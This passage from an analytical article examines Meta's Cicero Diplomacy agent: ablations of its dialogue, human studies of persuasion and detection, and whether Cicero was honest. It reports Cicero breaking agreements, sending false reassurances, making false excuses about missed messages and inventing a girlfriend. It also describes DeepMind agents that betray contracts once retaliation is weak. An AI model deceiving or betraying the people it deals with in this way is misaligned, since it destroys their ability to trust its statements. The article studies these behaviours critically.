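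Most of the scores have standard errors of one to two points. Against imitation agents, a silent Cicero scored less than half as much as one that talked, but removing the intents seemed to help slightly. Taken at face value, these results suggest that talking was extremely valuable and that the intents were useless.

The experiment that removed the intents also switched off all the filters, which had rejected many messages, so Cicero sent more. Switching off only the nonsense filters raised the score by about the same amount, which suggests that the extra messages produced the gain. The results of the talkative version support this explanation. The standard version in these simulations waited as long as a person might before sending a message, while the talkative version sent a planned message after 15 seconds, as Cicero did in the league games. This change roughly quadrupled the number of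 messages and raised the score from 32.0% to 50.4%.

Brown and colleagues found that an agent's score against imitation agents depended almost entirely on how many messages it sent, and that the content of the messages had no visible effect. In the archive of human games, players who exchange many friendly messages also tend to treat each other well. The imitation agents learned this pattern and acted friendly towards anyone who wrote to them often. Brown and colleagues warn that games against such agents may therefore be an unreliable test of changes to the dialogue.

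A later analysis of human games confirms that talk and success are correlated. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label eight tactics in webDiplomacy messages, including discussing moves, building rapport and apologising. All eight had weak positive correlations, from 0.13 to 0.24, with the number of centres a player gained that year. Each was also strongly correlated with how much the player wrote. Writing more may help a player win allies, but a player with good prospects also has more to discuss and more people who want to talk, and imitating human players gives an agent no way to separate these explanations.

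Sending more messages was less effective against copies of Cicero. Against six of them, the talkative version scored 15.7%, not clearly different from an equal share of 14.3%. A version that ignored all messages and sent none scored 10.5%, a drop too large to attribute to chance, so some kind of communication did help. The version without intents or filters scored 14.5%, with a standard error of 1.1 points. Removing them therefore had no large effect in these games, though a gain or loss of about two points could have gone undetected.

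People lose patience with a partner who contradicts themselves or proposes impossible moves, but Cicero's planner used messages only to predict orders, so a nonsensical message might have little effect on it. The simulated opponents may therefore have been unable to respond to the mistakes that intents were meant to prevent.

Only games with people could show how much the intents contributed to Cicero's score. The developers ran none without intents, and no other published experiment with human players isolates their effect. A clean test would change only whether the dialogue model received the intent, and keep the planner, the filters and the number of messages the same. If scores varied as much as they did in the Diplodocus tournament, the test would need roughly 150 to 250 games with each version for a true difference of five points to be twice its standard error.

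### Copies of Cicero with different kinds of speech

Researchers outside Meta later tested Cicero's communication more directly. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues first ran 180 games in which Cicero played all seven powers. In each game, they let three randomly chosen powers send messages and kept the other four silent. The three speakers all communicated in the same one of three ways, each used in 60 games:

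- They wrote normally, in unrestricted English.
- They wrote normally, but a program let through only messages about game actions.
- They sent random messages from earlier human games, matched only by year and by the powers of sender and recipient.

The games stopped after 14 movement turns. Wongkamjan and colleagues used a regression to estimate how a player's final number of centres depended on the power it played and how it communicated. Messages limited to game actions did best, adding 0.2 centres compared with random messages, but neither kind of meaningful message did significantly better than random ones. Playing France added 2.8 centres compared with playing Russia, an average power.

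The comparison with France mostly reflects how uneven the map is, since even a valuable skill could have a smaller effect than starting as the strongest power. The uncertainty around the 0.2-centre estimate is more informative about the effect of Cicero's speech. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.5 centres to a gain of 0.9, so the gain could be as large as nearly a fifth of an average player's 4.9 centres.

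The results fit those of Brown and colleagues, who also found that copies of Cicero gained little from changes in each other's messages. Both sets of results are limited as evidence about people, because a person who received random messages from old games would soon stop negotiating with the sender, whereas Cicero would keep calculating what the sender was likely to do.

### Two dozen games with people

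Wongkamjan and colleagues next ran 24 games with people recruited from Diplomacy forums. They paid each player at least $70 per game, which took about three hours. Turns lasted ten minutes, twice as long as in the league, and games typically ended after 14 movement turns. Two to four people played in each game, and copies of Cicero played the remaining powers. The people knew beforehand that they would face an AI. They marked the messages they sent and received as truthful or not, and guessed which of their opponents were human.

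Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, and Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that its strategy is probably superhuman. However, copies of Cicero held 99 of the 168 places in those games. If every player had been equally likely to win, Cicero would have won about 14 games. Twenty is still more than luck would usually produce, but Cicero's advantage is much smaller than the raw count suggests.

The average number of centres at the end gives a better comparison, because it sets people against Cicero in the same power.

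| Power | People | Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1.0 | 7.9 |
| England | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| France | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Germany | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| Italy | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Russia | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Turkey | 1.1 | 6.9 |

Cicero did better than people with every power, though only barely as Italy. Some of the human averages come from very few games, such as the five in which people played England. When several copies of Cicero were in one game, they may also have cooperated more easily with each other than with people, which would have raised their scores. Together with the league results, these games make it very likely that Cicero was stronger than a typical experienced player. Showing that it was superhuman would require games against six of the best players at once.

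### Measuring persuasion

To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked people to enter their planned orders before negotiating each turn. For Cicero, they used the intents it had computed. A message counted as an attempt to persuade if it suggested an order to the recipient. The attempt succeeded if that order was in the recipient's final plan but not in the original one. For example, if Germany planned to enter the North Sea but moved to Sweden after England suggested it, England had persuaded Germany.

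A program extracted the suggested orders from the messages. In a sample that experts checked, about 81% of the successful attempts at persuasion it reported were genuine, and it detected 72% of those the experts found. By this measure, people and Cicero both tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages, but people succeeded more often.

| Sender | Recipient | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
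| Person | Person | 21.1% |
| Cicero | Person | 10.9% |
| Person | Cicero | 8.6% |
| Cicero | Cicero | 7.0% |

A suggestion from Cicero was about half as likely to change a person's orders as one from another person. Cicero was also hard to persuade, as expected from the low anchor strength it used when choosing its own orders.

The players' attitudes may explain the gap between 21.1% and 10.9% as much as the messages do. Players knew that an AI was in the game and may have rejected even good suggestions from anyone they suspected of being one. In a survey with 42 responses, 52% disagreed that they had been able to make plans with the AIs, compared with 31% who disagreed about other players. Also, 52% did not enjoy talking to the AIs.

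The measure also leaves out some of the persuasion that matters most in Diplomacy. Reassuring a neighbour so that it doesn't attack would not count, because no suggested order appears in the neighbour's final action. The program looked back only one message, so it could miss an agreement that two players reached over a long discussion. A player who adopted a suggested order might also have thought of it without the message. The percentages help compare senders, but they do not measure how many of Cicero's centres came from persuasion.

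### Why players spotted Cicero

In the 2022 league, Cicero's opponents did not know they were playing an AI. The website told users that it took part in AI research, but Brown and colleagues did not disclose which games included Cicero. They wanted to see if it could pass as human, and they feared that people who knew would favour or attack it. Some players in the earlier no-press games had tried to identify the agent so they could attack it. The developers told all participants about Cicero after the experiment ended.

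Bakhtin and colleagues found no in-game messages suggesting that any player believed Cicero was an AI. One player wrote in a chat after a game that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but the suspicion did not spread. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that Cicero went undetected partly because players were under time pressure and because people sometimes make mistakes like Cicero's.

In the later study, Wongkamjan and colleagues used an F-score to measure how well players guessed which of the others were Cicero. The score combines the share of Ciceros a player found with the share of their accusations that were correct, and a perfect score is 1. The average rose from 0.58 after the first turn of movement to 0.81 at the end of the game. Players facing Cicero for the first time reached 0.77, and those who had faced it before did better.

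These scores can be high even if players cannot tell Cicero from people. In a game with three people and four Ciceros, each person has six opponents, four of which are Cicero. Someone who labelled all six as AI would find every Cicero and be right two thirds of the time, for an F-score of 0.80. Part of the rise could therefore come from players becoming more willing to label everyone as AI. In the survey, only 29% agreed that they could identify all the AIs. The advantage of returning players is better evidence that Cicero had a recognisable style.

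The two studies are compatible because they tested different things. In the league, people had five minutes to manage six conversations and no particular reason to look for a machine. In the later games, held after Meta had publicly announced Cicero, players had twice as long, knew an AI was playing and had to judge whether each opponent was human. Most of those opponents were copies of the same program, so players could also compare several examples of its writing. The league shows that Cicero could go unnoticed by people who were not looking for an AI, which is much easier than avoiding detection by people trying to identify one.

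### Cicero as an adviser

Wongkamjan and colleagues planned another 5 to 10 games with people in which Cicero could send only messages about game actions. These games would have tested how much Cicero's other messages helped it, although only a very large effect would have been detectable in so few games. The group's later work addressed other questions. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) used Cicero's value function to look for deceptive proposals in recorded games. A further study with people used Cicero as an adviser.

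*Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) described a study in which 41 people played 12 games against copies of Cicero. Some were experienced players, and others had never played. On each turn, the researchers randomly gave each person suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither. The suggestions came from PHOLUS, a version of Cicero that could see the person's planned moves and conversations.

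| | Suggested moves accepted | Suggested messages accepted |
|---|---|---|
| New players | 32.6% | 6.3% |
| Experienced players | 6.4% | 3.4% |

Because the type of help varied at random, the study comes closer than the others to separating the value of Cicero's moves from that of its words. Gu and colleagues estimated how each type affected the number of centres a player gained or lost on a turn. Suggested moves had a slight positive effect, moves and messages together had the largest positive effect, and messages alone had a negative effect. The estimates are small, with a reduction of about 0.05 centres per turn for players who received no advice.

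One explanation is that Cicero's messages are useful mainly when they accompany Cicero's moves. PHOLUS based its suggested messages on the moves a person had entered, and a well-written request cannot make up for a poor plan. The evidence for this is limited because people rejected more than 90% of the messages. Some rejected messages still influenced players. For example, one player rejected the suggestion "bounce in Galicia again?" but sent the same question in slightly different words. Advice could also affect later turns, after the type of help the player received had changed.

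In other cases, people had a better idea of whom to talk to. One player, who was playing Italy, had captured Warsaw and expected Russia to take it back. PHOLUS suggested evasive replies to Russia's complaints. The player ignored these suggestions and asked Turkey to support the unit in Warsaw. With Turkey's help, Italy kept the city.

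## Whether Cicero was honest

People who negotiated with Cicero had to decide whether to believe it. Its developers called it largely honest, and their critics called it an expert liar. They disagree partly about what Cicero did and partly about what honesty requires. Suppose that Cicero is playing France, with a fleet in Brest, and that England wants the fleet to stay out of the English Channel. Cicero could mislead England in several ways:

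- It could lie, by promising to stay out while planning to move in. Wongkamjan and colleagues, following earlier research on Diplomacy, describe a lie as saying what one knows to be false in order to deceive.
- It could break a commitment, by promising to stay out and then moving in, whatever it was planning when it made the promise.
- It could withhold its plan, by saying nothing about the fleet.
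- It could do any of these things as part of a pattern. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as systematically causing false beliefs "in the pursuit of some outcome other than the truth".

Park and colleagues call a program deceptive if it regularly behaves in ways that people would call deceptive in a human being, whether or not it has beliefs or goals. The word "lie" is harder to apply, because a lie depends on what the speaker knows. For Cicero, the nearest test is whether a message contradicted the plan or other information it had when it sent the message.

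### What Meta claimed

In the *Science* paper, Brown and colleagues say that they controlled Cicero's dialogue through the planner to make it "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". The claim rests on how they chose intents. Cicero's half of each intent was the action it currently planned to take, so a message that followed the intent would match its plan. They explain in the supplement that the planner settled on a single action "to avoid inconsistency between dialogue and behavior".

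This makes Cicero's messages match its current plan, but Cicero can still change the plan later or leave out the parts that matter most to the player reading them. The *Science* paper doesn't report how often Cicero kept its word. Its closest evidence is that experts found about 93% of the dialogue model's unfiltered messages fit the plan.

Lewis, one of the developers, made a stronger claim in 2022. Park and colleagues quote him as saying that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab".

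Park and colleagues also say the developers trained Cicero on a "truthful" subset of the human games. This is only partly right, because the developers used that subset to train the network that labelled messages with intents, not the dialogue model itself. Better labels made Cicero's messages match the planner's intents more closely, but they would have done so even if the planner had supplied false intents. Cicero's honesty about its plans came from the decision to supply the action it really planned to take.

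### How a sincere promise could fail

Cicero could make a promise that matched its plan and still break it a few minutes later. Here is an invented example with the fleet in Brest:

1. The planner estimates Cicero's expected score at 0.200 if the fleet goes to the Mid-Atlantic and 0.195 if it enters the Channel. It chooses the Mid-Atlantic, and Cicero tells England that the Channel will stay clear.
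2. Germany proposes a joint attack on England. The planner recalculates, as it normally does after every message, and now expects German help. The estimate for entering the Channel rises to 0.225.
3. The promise to England still has some influence, because the anchor policy takes it as input. Suppose the anchor policy gives 90% to the Mid-Atlantic and 10% to the Channel. That favours the Mid-Atlantic by 0.003 × ln 9, or about 0.007. Entering the Channel is better by 0.025, so it becomes Cicero's new plan.
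4. Cicero could now warn England, but a warning would help England defend, and the value-based filter tends to discard messages that do this. Nothing in the system looks for earlier promises that a new plan would break.
5. The negotiation period ends, and Cicero sends its fleet into the Channel.

Cicero never said anything false about its plan, yet England has good reason to feel cheated. When people promise to stay out of the Channel, they usually state their current plan and also imply that they won't drop it for a slightly better offer. Cicero's planner had no way to guarantee that. In this example, an advantage of less than one percentage point would have been enough to make it switch plans.

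Diplomacy players know that agreements do not bind anyone, so England should not have taken the promise at face value. People also change their plans without telling everyone. In an example from Wongkamjan and colleagues, Germany agrees to enter Sweden but then goes to Denmark to defend against France, without informing England. They count this as deception even if Germany meant no harm, because England may have acted on the agreement, but it would not be a lie by the test used here.

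### Messages that did not match the plan

Cicero's words did not always follow its intent. The *Science* paper acknowledges that it occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans.

The developers' test of the intent check on an early version of Cicero gives a rough idea of how often Cicero's messages contradicted its intent. The check missed 7 contradictions, about 0.9% of the messages that passed it. At that rate, Cicero would have sent about 50 such messages in its 40 league games, or slightly more than one per game. The final version may have sent fewer, since other filters would have removed some of them.

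Most of these contradictions probably began as errors in the dialogue model, but the value-based filter could favour errors that helped Cicero. Suppose Cicero plans to enter the Channel and the dialogue model mistakenly writes that the fleet is staying home. If the intent check misses the error, the value-based filter will rate the message highly because England is less likely to defend after reading it. An error that revealed the attack would get a low rating. False reassurances could therefore have a better chance of reaching the other player without any part of Cicero planning a lie.

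The intent also covered only orders. It did not restrict what Cicero wrote about its reasons, earlier turns or itself, and the dialogue model filled in these details by imitating people.

### Silence and a convenient excuse

In *AI Finds A Way*, Zijlstra, the expert player on Cicero's team, describes how Cicero misled people by staying silent, even though its messages matched its plans. When it planned to attack a player or do something else the player would resent, the dialogue model produced candidate messages that were honest about the plan. The filter rejected all of them as bad for Cicero, so Cicero sent nothing. It sometimes did the same when an ally turned down its proposal and suggested something less favourable.

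The supplement describes a weaker value-based filter that discards only three of eight candidate messages, so that filter alone could not have stopped Cicero from sending a message. The other filters might have rejected the remaining five, or the message scheduler might not have triggered a message at all. Either way, Cicero's silence fits the developers' aims. Brown and colleagues compare negotiation to Rock-Paper-Scissors, in which a player should not announce a plan to play Rock.

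Cicero's developers designed the filter to withhold harmful information. The filter predicted each recipient's orders with and without particular messages in the conversation, so it had an explicit model of the opponent. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* therefore misdescribes Cicero when it cites the system as a case in which hiding information emerged without such a model.

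If Cicero had already promised England that it would stay out of the Channel, not mentioning a new plan left England relying on a promise Cicero no longer planned to keep, even though silence alone is not a false statement.

After such a silence, Cicero often apologized and claimed not to have seen a message in time. This was untrue in the cases Zijlstra describes. Cicero had received the message, and the planner had kept the move it preferred. Zijlstra presumes that Cicero picked up the excuse from human games, where people often use it after a silence. The intent check could not catch the false excuse, because the intent did not record why Cicero had stopped writing. When the excuse worked, Cicero was better off than if it had openly refused the other player's proposal.

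Zijlstra says there was a good strategic reason to keep Cicero's messages honest about its plans, because each lie makes the other player less likely to trust the liar later. This reason came from the system's designers. Cicero's planner could not have derived it, since it evaluated a message only by its effect on the current turn's orders.

### The examples in *AI Deception*

Park and colleagues looked through transcripts of Cicero's games and concluded that it "turned out to be an expert liar". Their survey, which appeared as a preprint in August 2023 and in the journal *Patterns* the following year, gives four examples.

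Two examples are from game 438141, in which Cicero played France. In one, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England seemed convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that Cicero cannot simply have changed its mind, because it planned the betrayal with Germany before it made the alliance with England.

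The order of the messages is suspicious, but it doesn't settle what Cicero was planning when it wrote to England. Neither its agreement with Germany nor its agreement with England bound the planner, and the plan could have changed between messages. Only a comparison with Cicero's intent at that moment could show that the reassurance was false when Cicero sent it. If the planner had already chosen the attack, the message was a false reassurance of the kind that filtering could let through. The dialogue model received Cicero's conversations with all six other players, so its input included the talk of an invasion when it wrote to England. It had also learned from people who conspire with one player while calming another.

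Cicero could therefore have come very close to a premeditated lie within one turn, by choosing an attack and then favouring messages that left the victim undefended. But it could not have planned a false friendship over several turns, because its planner did not carry plans from one turn to the next or calculate the later effects of messages.

Park and colleagues say Cicero's repeated deception helped it win the game, in which it finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. They may be right, but one game is not enough to separate the effect of the deception from that of good moves.

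In the other example from this game, Cicero agreed with England on a demilitarised zone, an area both sides would leave empty, but soon proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England. Replanning would produce this behaviour, which fits the charge of betrayal whether or not the original agreement was sincere.

In another betrayal, Cicero, playing Austria, made a non-aggression agreement with the person playing Russia and then attacked. When Russia asked why, Cicero said it had expected Russia to take the gains available in Turkey and then attack Austria. The planner estimated how likely Russia was to attack, so the answer could have been close to the truth. But the dialogue model did not receive the planner's reasons. It wrote an explanation a person might give, so any match with the planner's calculation would have been partly luck.

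In the remaining example, Cicero made a false statement about its own circumstances. The computers running it stopped working for ten minutes, and a player later asked where it had been. According to Dinan, one of the developers, Cicero answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. The word list that blocked talk about a personal life missed this message. The simplest explanation for the message is imitation, since people in online games often explain an absence this way. It may also have increased the player's trust by making Cicero seem human, as Park and colleagues suggest.

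*we need to talk about cicero*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls it strange that Meta's article mentioned none of these incidents. The article acknowledged contradictions and other errors in general terms, but did not say that Cicero broke agreements or invented a girlfriend.

When the *Patterns* version appeared, Courthouse News quoted Park as saying that Meta's AI had "learned to be a master of deception". A Meta spokesperson, quoted by FinTech Weekly, replied that Cicero was "purely a research project" with models trained only to play Diplomacy, and that Meta had no plans to use the research. The spokesperson addressed the risk that Cicero posed outside the game, but not the charge that the claim about honesty was wrong.

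### How often Cicero and people broke their word

Examples picked from transcripts can show that Cicero misled people, but not how often. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 games that provide some rates. A program extracted the moves each sender committed to, including those agreed to at another player's request, and flagged a broken commitment if the move was missing from the sender's final orders.

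| Sender | Recipient | Messages | Flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |
| Person | Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Cicero | Person | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% |
| Cicero | Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% |

Per message, people broke commitments to one another about twice as often as Cicero broke commitments to people. Much of that difference comes from Cicero sending more messages, about 205 per game for each power it played, compared with 107 for each person. The number of messages flagged as broken commitments per player per game was almost the same, at 1.3 for Cicero and 1.4 for people.

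The program was also unreliable. In a sample that Wongkamjan and colleagues checked, only 51% of the broken commitments it flagged were genuine, and it found 71% of the real ones. Complex English caused many of the errors, so the program may have misread people's messages more often than Cicero's. These figures make it unlikely that Cicero broke specific promises much more often than people did, but they don't establish that Cicero was more reliable than people.

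The program could only check promises about particular moves, and it looked back only one message. It missed broken alliances, including one in which a person playing Italy deceived Cicero. It would probably have missed most of what Park and colleagues describe, such as breaking a non-aggression agreement or offering to defend England if somebody else attacked. Cicero could therefore have betrayed allies regularly and still have a low rate in this table.

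No comparable lie rate exists for Cicero. People marked their own messages as truthful or not, but nobody could do this for Cicero's messages. Wongkamjan and colleagues logged its intents, which would let researchers compare each promise with the plan behind it, but their measure of broken commitments uses only the final orders.

People marked 273 (5.3%) of their messages to Cicero as lies, and 45 (2.0%) of their messages to one another. These percentages are more informative than the 3.7% and 0.6% that Wongkamjan and colleagues get by dividing both counts by all the messages that people sent, because they use only the messages sent to each kind of recipient. The researchers think that people lied more to Cicero because they believed it would not hold a grudge.

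People marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. But they were poor at spotting lies. Recipients identified only five of the 45 lies that people told one another, and they wrongly suspected 157 other messages. Their suspicions are therefore better evidence that they distrusted Cicero than that it lied. Players knew that a machine was in the game, and a contradiction caused by a language model's error could easily look like a lie.

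Jonathan May, who worked on the study, reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Park. USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) quotes him saying that Cicero "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous". This fits the finding that people persuaded one another about twice as often as Cicero persuaded them.

### Which charges hold

Meta's claim mostly holds if honesty means stating one's current plan truthfully. Cicero's design favoured such statements, and the available tests suggest it seldom contradicted its plan outright. The claim fails if honesty also requires keeping an agreement when a better opportunity appears, or warning a partner that the plan has changed. Cicero's developers gave it no reliable way to do either.

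Lewis's claim that Cicero would never intentionally backstab is too strong. Cicero could attack a partner because its planner scored the attack higher than the alternatives, and such an attack was as intentional as any other move it made. The claim could be true only if it means that Cicero never made an agreement while already planning to break it, and even that is doubtful because its messages didn't always match its intents.

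Cicero did betray its allies. It is also fair to call the betrayals systematic, if that means Cicero would break any agreement for a modest gain in expected score. The evidence does not show that betrayals were unusually frequent. It is plausible that Cicero premeditated deception within a single turn, but the North Sea example does not prove it, and Cicero's design rules out planning a deception over several turns. Calling Cicero an "expert liar" overstates the evidence, which consists of a few selected examples and does not measure how well Cicero lied compared with people.

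By Park and colleagues' own definition of deception, the strongest case against Cicero came from Zijlstra three years later. Cicero repeatedly made a false excuse about missed messages, which helped it keep allies whose wishes it had ignored. Zijlstra was speaking from memory and gave no counts, but he had worked on the system and had no obvious reason to make it look worse. The value-based filter also supports this case, because it rated messages by what readers would do next and not by whether they left readers with an accurate picture.

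### Not telling opponents about the AI

People in the 2022 league also falsely believed that all their opponents were human, which did not depend on Cicero's plans. The experimenters chose to let them believe this so that they could test whether Cicero passed as a person and so that players would not favour or attack it for being an AI.

Earlier research had found that people talk differently to machines, and the later games support the worry about fairness. Players who knew that a machine was in the game lied to Cicero more than twice as often per message as they lied to one another. Meta's researchers could still have told players in the league that an AI was playing without saying which power it controlled, as they did in the tournament with Diplodocus and as Wongkamjan and colleagues did in their study. This would have made it harder for players to single Cicero out, but they would have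 been looking for a machine, making the games a much less useful test of whether Cicero could pass unnoticed.

The wish to avoid detection also affected Cicero's design. Brown and colleagues list an unnatural rhythm of messages as a risk because it could reveal that the sender was not human. But they also blocked talk about a personal life, which reduced the number of false claims about having a human life, although that was not their purpose.

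When the developers told participants about Cicero after the experiment, they gave them a way to contact the team and asked for consent to publish their conversations. Players could refuse publication, but by then they had already taken part in the experiment. Some had spent hours negotiating with Cicero, and others had lost a tournament to it.

Brown and colleagues mention in the supplement that laws requiring bots to identify themselves in commercial or political settings are one protection against manipulative uses of this technology. Such laws would probably not have covered a board-game league. Park and colleagues recommend a broader rule, under which people could always clearly distinguish an AI system and its output from a human being, and Meta could not have run its blind test under that rule.

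## What intent control constrained, and play without it

Intent control tied Cicero's messages to the action it planned at the time, and they seem to have seldom contradicted that plan outright. Whether similar control could restrain a planner with worse aims depends on what an intent can rule out.

### What an intent could and could not limit

Every order in an intent is legal. Brown and colleagues say that this limited talk of impossible moves, because the dialogue model never received one to write about. The restriction to legal orders did little to restrain Cicero's conduct, since the rules of Diplomacy allow a player to attack an ally. It would matter much more in a setting where the rules banned the worst actions and a program could list the permitted ones.

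People can also read an intent. Someone who knows the notation can see within seconds that Cicero plans to send its fleet into the English Channel, which would be very hard to learn by inspecting a neural network. But this requires access to Cicero's logs, and England saw only the messages. A log of intents would also not show how the value-based filter affected wording. If the filter discarded a question that would have drawn Germany's attention to Munich, an auditor could find out only from the rejected messages and their scores.

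Because orders have exact meanings, the developers could check messages against them. They used a network to estimate whether a message made Cicero's planned action less likely, and they could count how many known contradictions this caught (13 of 20 in the early test). A plan like "stay friendly with Germany" would be much harder to check, because people would disagree about which messages fit it.

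The check could cover only what orders express. Bakhtin and colleagues print part of a test game in which Cicero, playing France, wanted Tunis and one of the developers, playing Turkey, refused to give it up. Cicero suggested that Turkey take Serbia and Rome instead. When Turkey called them impossible targets, Cicero listed two moves, from Greece to the Ionian Sea and from there to the Tyrrhenian Sea, and Turkey changed its mind. An intent can contain both moves, but not Cicero's statement that it needed Tunis or its prediction that Austria would collapse after Rome fell. The dialogue model supplied those, and they may or may not have matched anything the planner had calculated.

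Intent control also does not constrain the planner's objective. If Cicero were rewarded only for ruining Germany, rather than for its expected score, the planner would choose different orders. Those orders would still be legal and readable, and the dialogue model could write messages to match them. Brown and colleagues acknowledge the general problem in their discussion of manipulation, where they relate their method to the wider aim of aligning AI with intentions and note that an intention can itself be harmful or misinformed.

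### Whether honesty was imposed or merely paid

Cicero's planner never decided whether to be honest. The design gave it one action to announce, which was the action it meant to play. To lie on purpose, it would have needed to choose the announced action separately. If $b$ is the announced action and $m_b$ is a message written to match it, a planner with that freedom could look for the $b$ that maximises

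$$\sum_{a_j}\pi_j(a_j\mid m_b)\,V_i(a_i,a_j)$$

Cicero used this sum to score messages, where $a_i$ is the action it really intends and $a_j$ is the recipient's action. Its design fixes $b$ at $a_i$.

In the earlier example of France's attack on Burgundy, France's expected score was 0.240 if Germany did not defend and 0.200 if it did. Announcing the attack was worth 0.204, and a bland message that left a 40% chance of a defence was worth 0.224. Suppose that falsely announcing a move to Spain would lower the chance of a defence to 15%. That message would be worth 0.234, more than either alternative. The calculation includes no penalty for the lie, because Germany's anger on later turns is beyond the horizon that Cicero used for dialogue. A planner that could choose $b$ by this score would have lied whenever it predicted that the lie would work.

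The developers required honesty about current plans from a planner whose scoring would have favoured lying. The expert who reviewed the check against the plan in five self-play games found no blocked message that would have helped Cicero by contradicting its plan. But the dialogue model had produced those contradictions by accident, whereas a planner would choose lies for their effect. The *Science* paper reports no games with a version that could announce false plans, so it remains unknown whether lying would have raised Cicero's score against people.

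Even if lying scored better, Cicero as built would have kept supplying true intents, because its planner could not supply false ones. A developer who cared only about winning could remove this restriction by changing half of the intent. The dialogue model would probably have worked with false intents too. True but hostile intents were sometimes unlike its training data. A false, friendly intent would have resembled that data more closely, so the resulting message might well have read more naturally than an honest one.

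### Agreements backed by punishment

Two weeks after Meta announced Cicero, a team mostly from DeepMind published *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022), which took a different approach to honesty in Diplomacy. Its agents negotiated through formal contracts instead of English. A contract restricts the actions that two players may take on the next turn. It is supposed to make a player's later orders follow what the player agreed to, whereas intents made Cicero's messages follow its plan.

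Kramár and colleagues tested two kinds of contract. Under a peace contract, neither player may move into a province the other occupies, enter or hold a supply centre the other owns, or help another unit to do so. It takes effect if both players propose it. The second kind specifies every order both players will give. Each agent can propose one such contract to each of the others, then chooses one from those it has made or received. A deal exists only if both sides choose the same contract.

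The agents began as no-press players, trained first on human games and then by reinforcement learning. To judge a peace contract, an agent simulates the next turn with and without it and makes the proposal if the contract raises its own estimated chance of winning. For contracts that name every order, it samples many combinations of actions and ranks them with the Nash bargaining solution, a standard idea from game theory. This picks the deal with the highest value of

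$$(d_1-d_1^0)(d_2-d_2^0)$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the two players' chances of winning with the deal, and $d_1^0$ and $d_2^0$ are their chances without it. (The agents adjust the no-deal figures for the bargains that each side might strike with somebody else.)

Suppose France has a 15% chance of winning without a deal and England has 12%. One contract would raise these to 22% and 13%, and another to 18% and 16%. The agents would settle on the second, even though France would prefer the first, because the product of the two players' gains is larger (3 × 4 = 12, compared with 7 × 1 = 7). Cicero, playing France, would have proposed the first if England's part in it was plausible enough.

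When all agents kept their deals, those that could negotiate won more often than otherwise identical agents that could not communicate. They won up to 2.49 times as often with contracts that named every order, and up to 56% more often with peace contracts. The advantage grew with the number of negotiating agents in the game.

Kramár and colleagues then let agents break their contracts, and added others that responded to this.

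| Agent | What it does with a contract |
|---|---|
| Baseline Negotiator | Always keeps it |
| Simple Deviator | Agrees to it, then chooses orders as if it did not exist |
| Conditional Deviator | Agrees to it, then chooses the best orders on the assumption that the partner will keep it |
| Binary Negotiator | Keeps it, but makes no more deals with a player who breaks one |
| Sanctioning Agent | Keeps it, but works against a player who breaks one for the rest of the game |
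| Learned Deviator | Keeps it until breaking it looks safe and profitable |

Both simpler deviators easily beat the Baseline Negotiators, with the Conditional Deviator winning two to three times as often as the Baseline Negotiators. Its rule resembles how Cicero chose its orders, except that Cicero allowed for the chance that its partner would cheat too.

Refusing further deals reduced the deviators' advantage, and active punishment reduced it more. A Sanctioning Agent ranks its actions by $V_i-\alpha V_j$, its own chance of winning minus a multiple of the deviator's. Kramár and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1. For example, if one action would leave the agent with a 20% chance and the deviator with 18%, and another would leave them with 18% and 10%, the agent takes the second. It gives up two percentage points to lower the deviator's chance by eight. Once Sanctioning Agents outnumbered Conditional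 Deviators, they won much more often than the deviators did.

The Learned Deviator cheated more selectively, breaking a contract only when the immediate gain was above one threshold and the other players' remaining ability to retaliate was below another. Kramár and colleagues tuned both thresholds for the best results against six Sanctioning Agents. The tuned agent kept 99.8% of its peace contracts and 99.7% of the more detailed ones. It still won slightly more often than its opponents, by 1.7% with peace contracts and 1.0% with the others. If every game had one winner, the 1.7% advantage would mean winning about 14.5% of games, compared with 14.3% for each opponent.

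With peace contracts, the agent first betrayed another player on turn 82 on average, in games that lasted 101 turns, and it won 53% of the games in which it betrayed anyone. Its calculation favoured honesty while the others could punish a breach, and betrayal once they no longer could. A Cicero that could work out the later effects of its messages might have behaved similarly, keeping its word for most of a game and breaking it near the end. This is a serious weakness in relying on incentives to keep a powerful planner honest, because the planner has least reason to keep its word when nobody can resist it.

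The experiment made punishment easier than it usually is. A contract defines exactly which actions break it, so every Sanctioning Agent detected every breach of its own deals. Cicero's partners had to interpret promises in English, and a player who felt cheated could not always tell a lie from a change of plan. Punishing others also put the punisher at a disadvantage. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents was nearly but not fully stable, because an agent can gain by no longer punishing others or by starting to break contracts itself. All the players were programs, and their training did not keep their play close to human play.

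### One language model doing both jobs

Since 2025, researchers have also tested general language models that receive no training on Diplomacy and handle both the planning and the talking. *Democratizing Diplomacy*, published in August 2025, describes software that gives a model a written account of the board, including nearby enemies and each unit's possible orders. The model also receives its goals, its view of each rival and a private diary. It writes messages to the other players, summarises the talks and then writes its orders. The system has no separate planner to calculate expected scores and no value function to check whether proposals are good.

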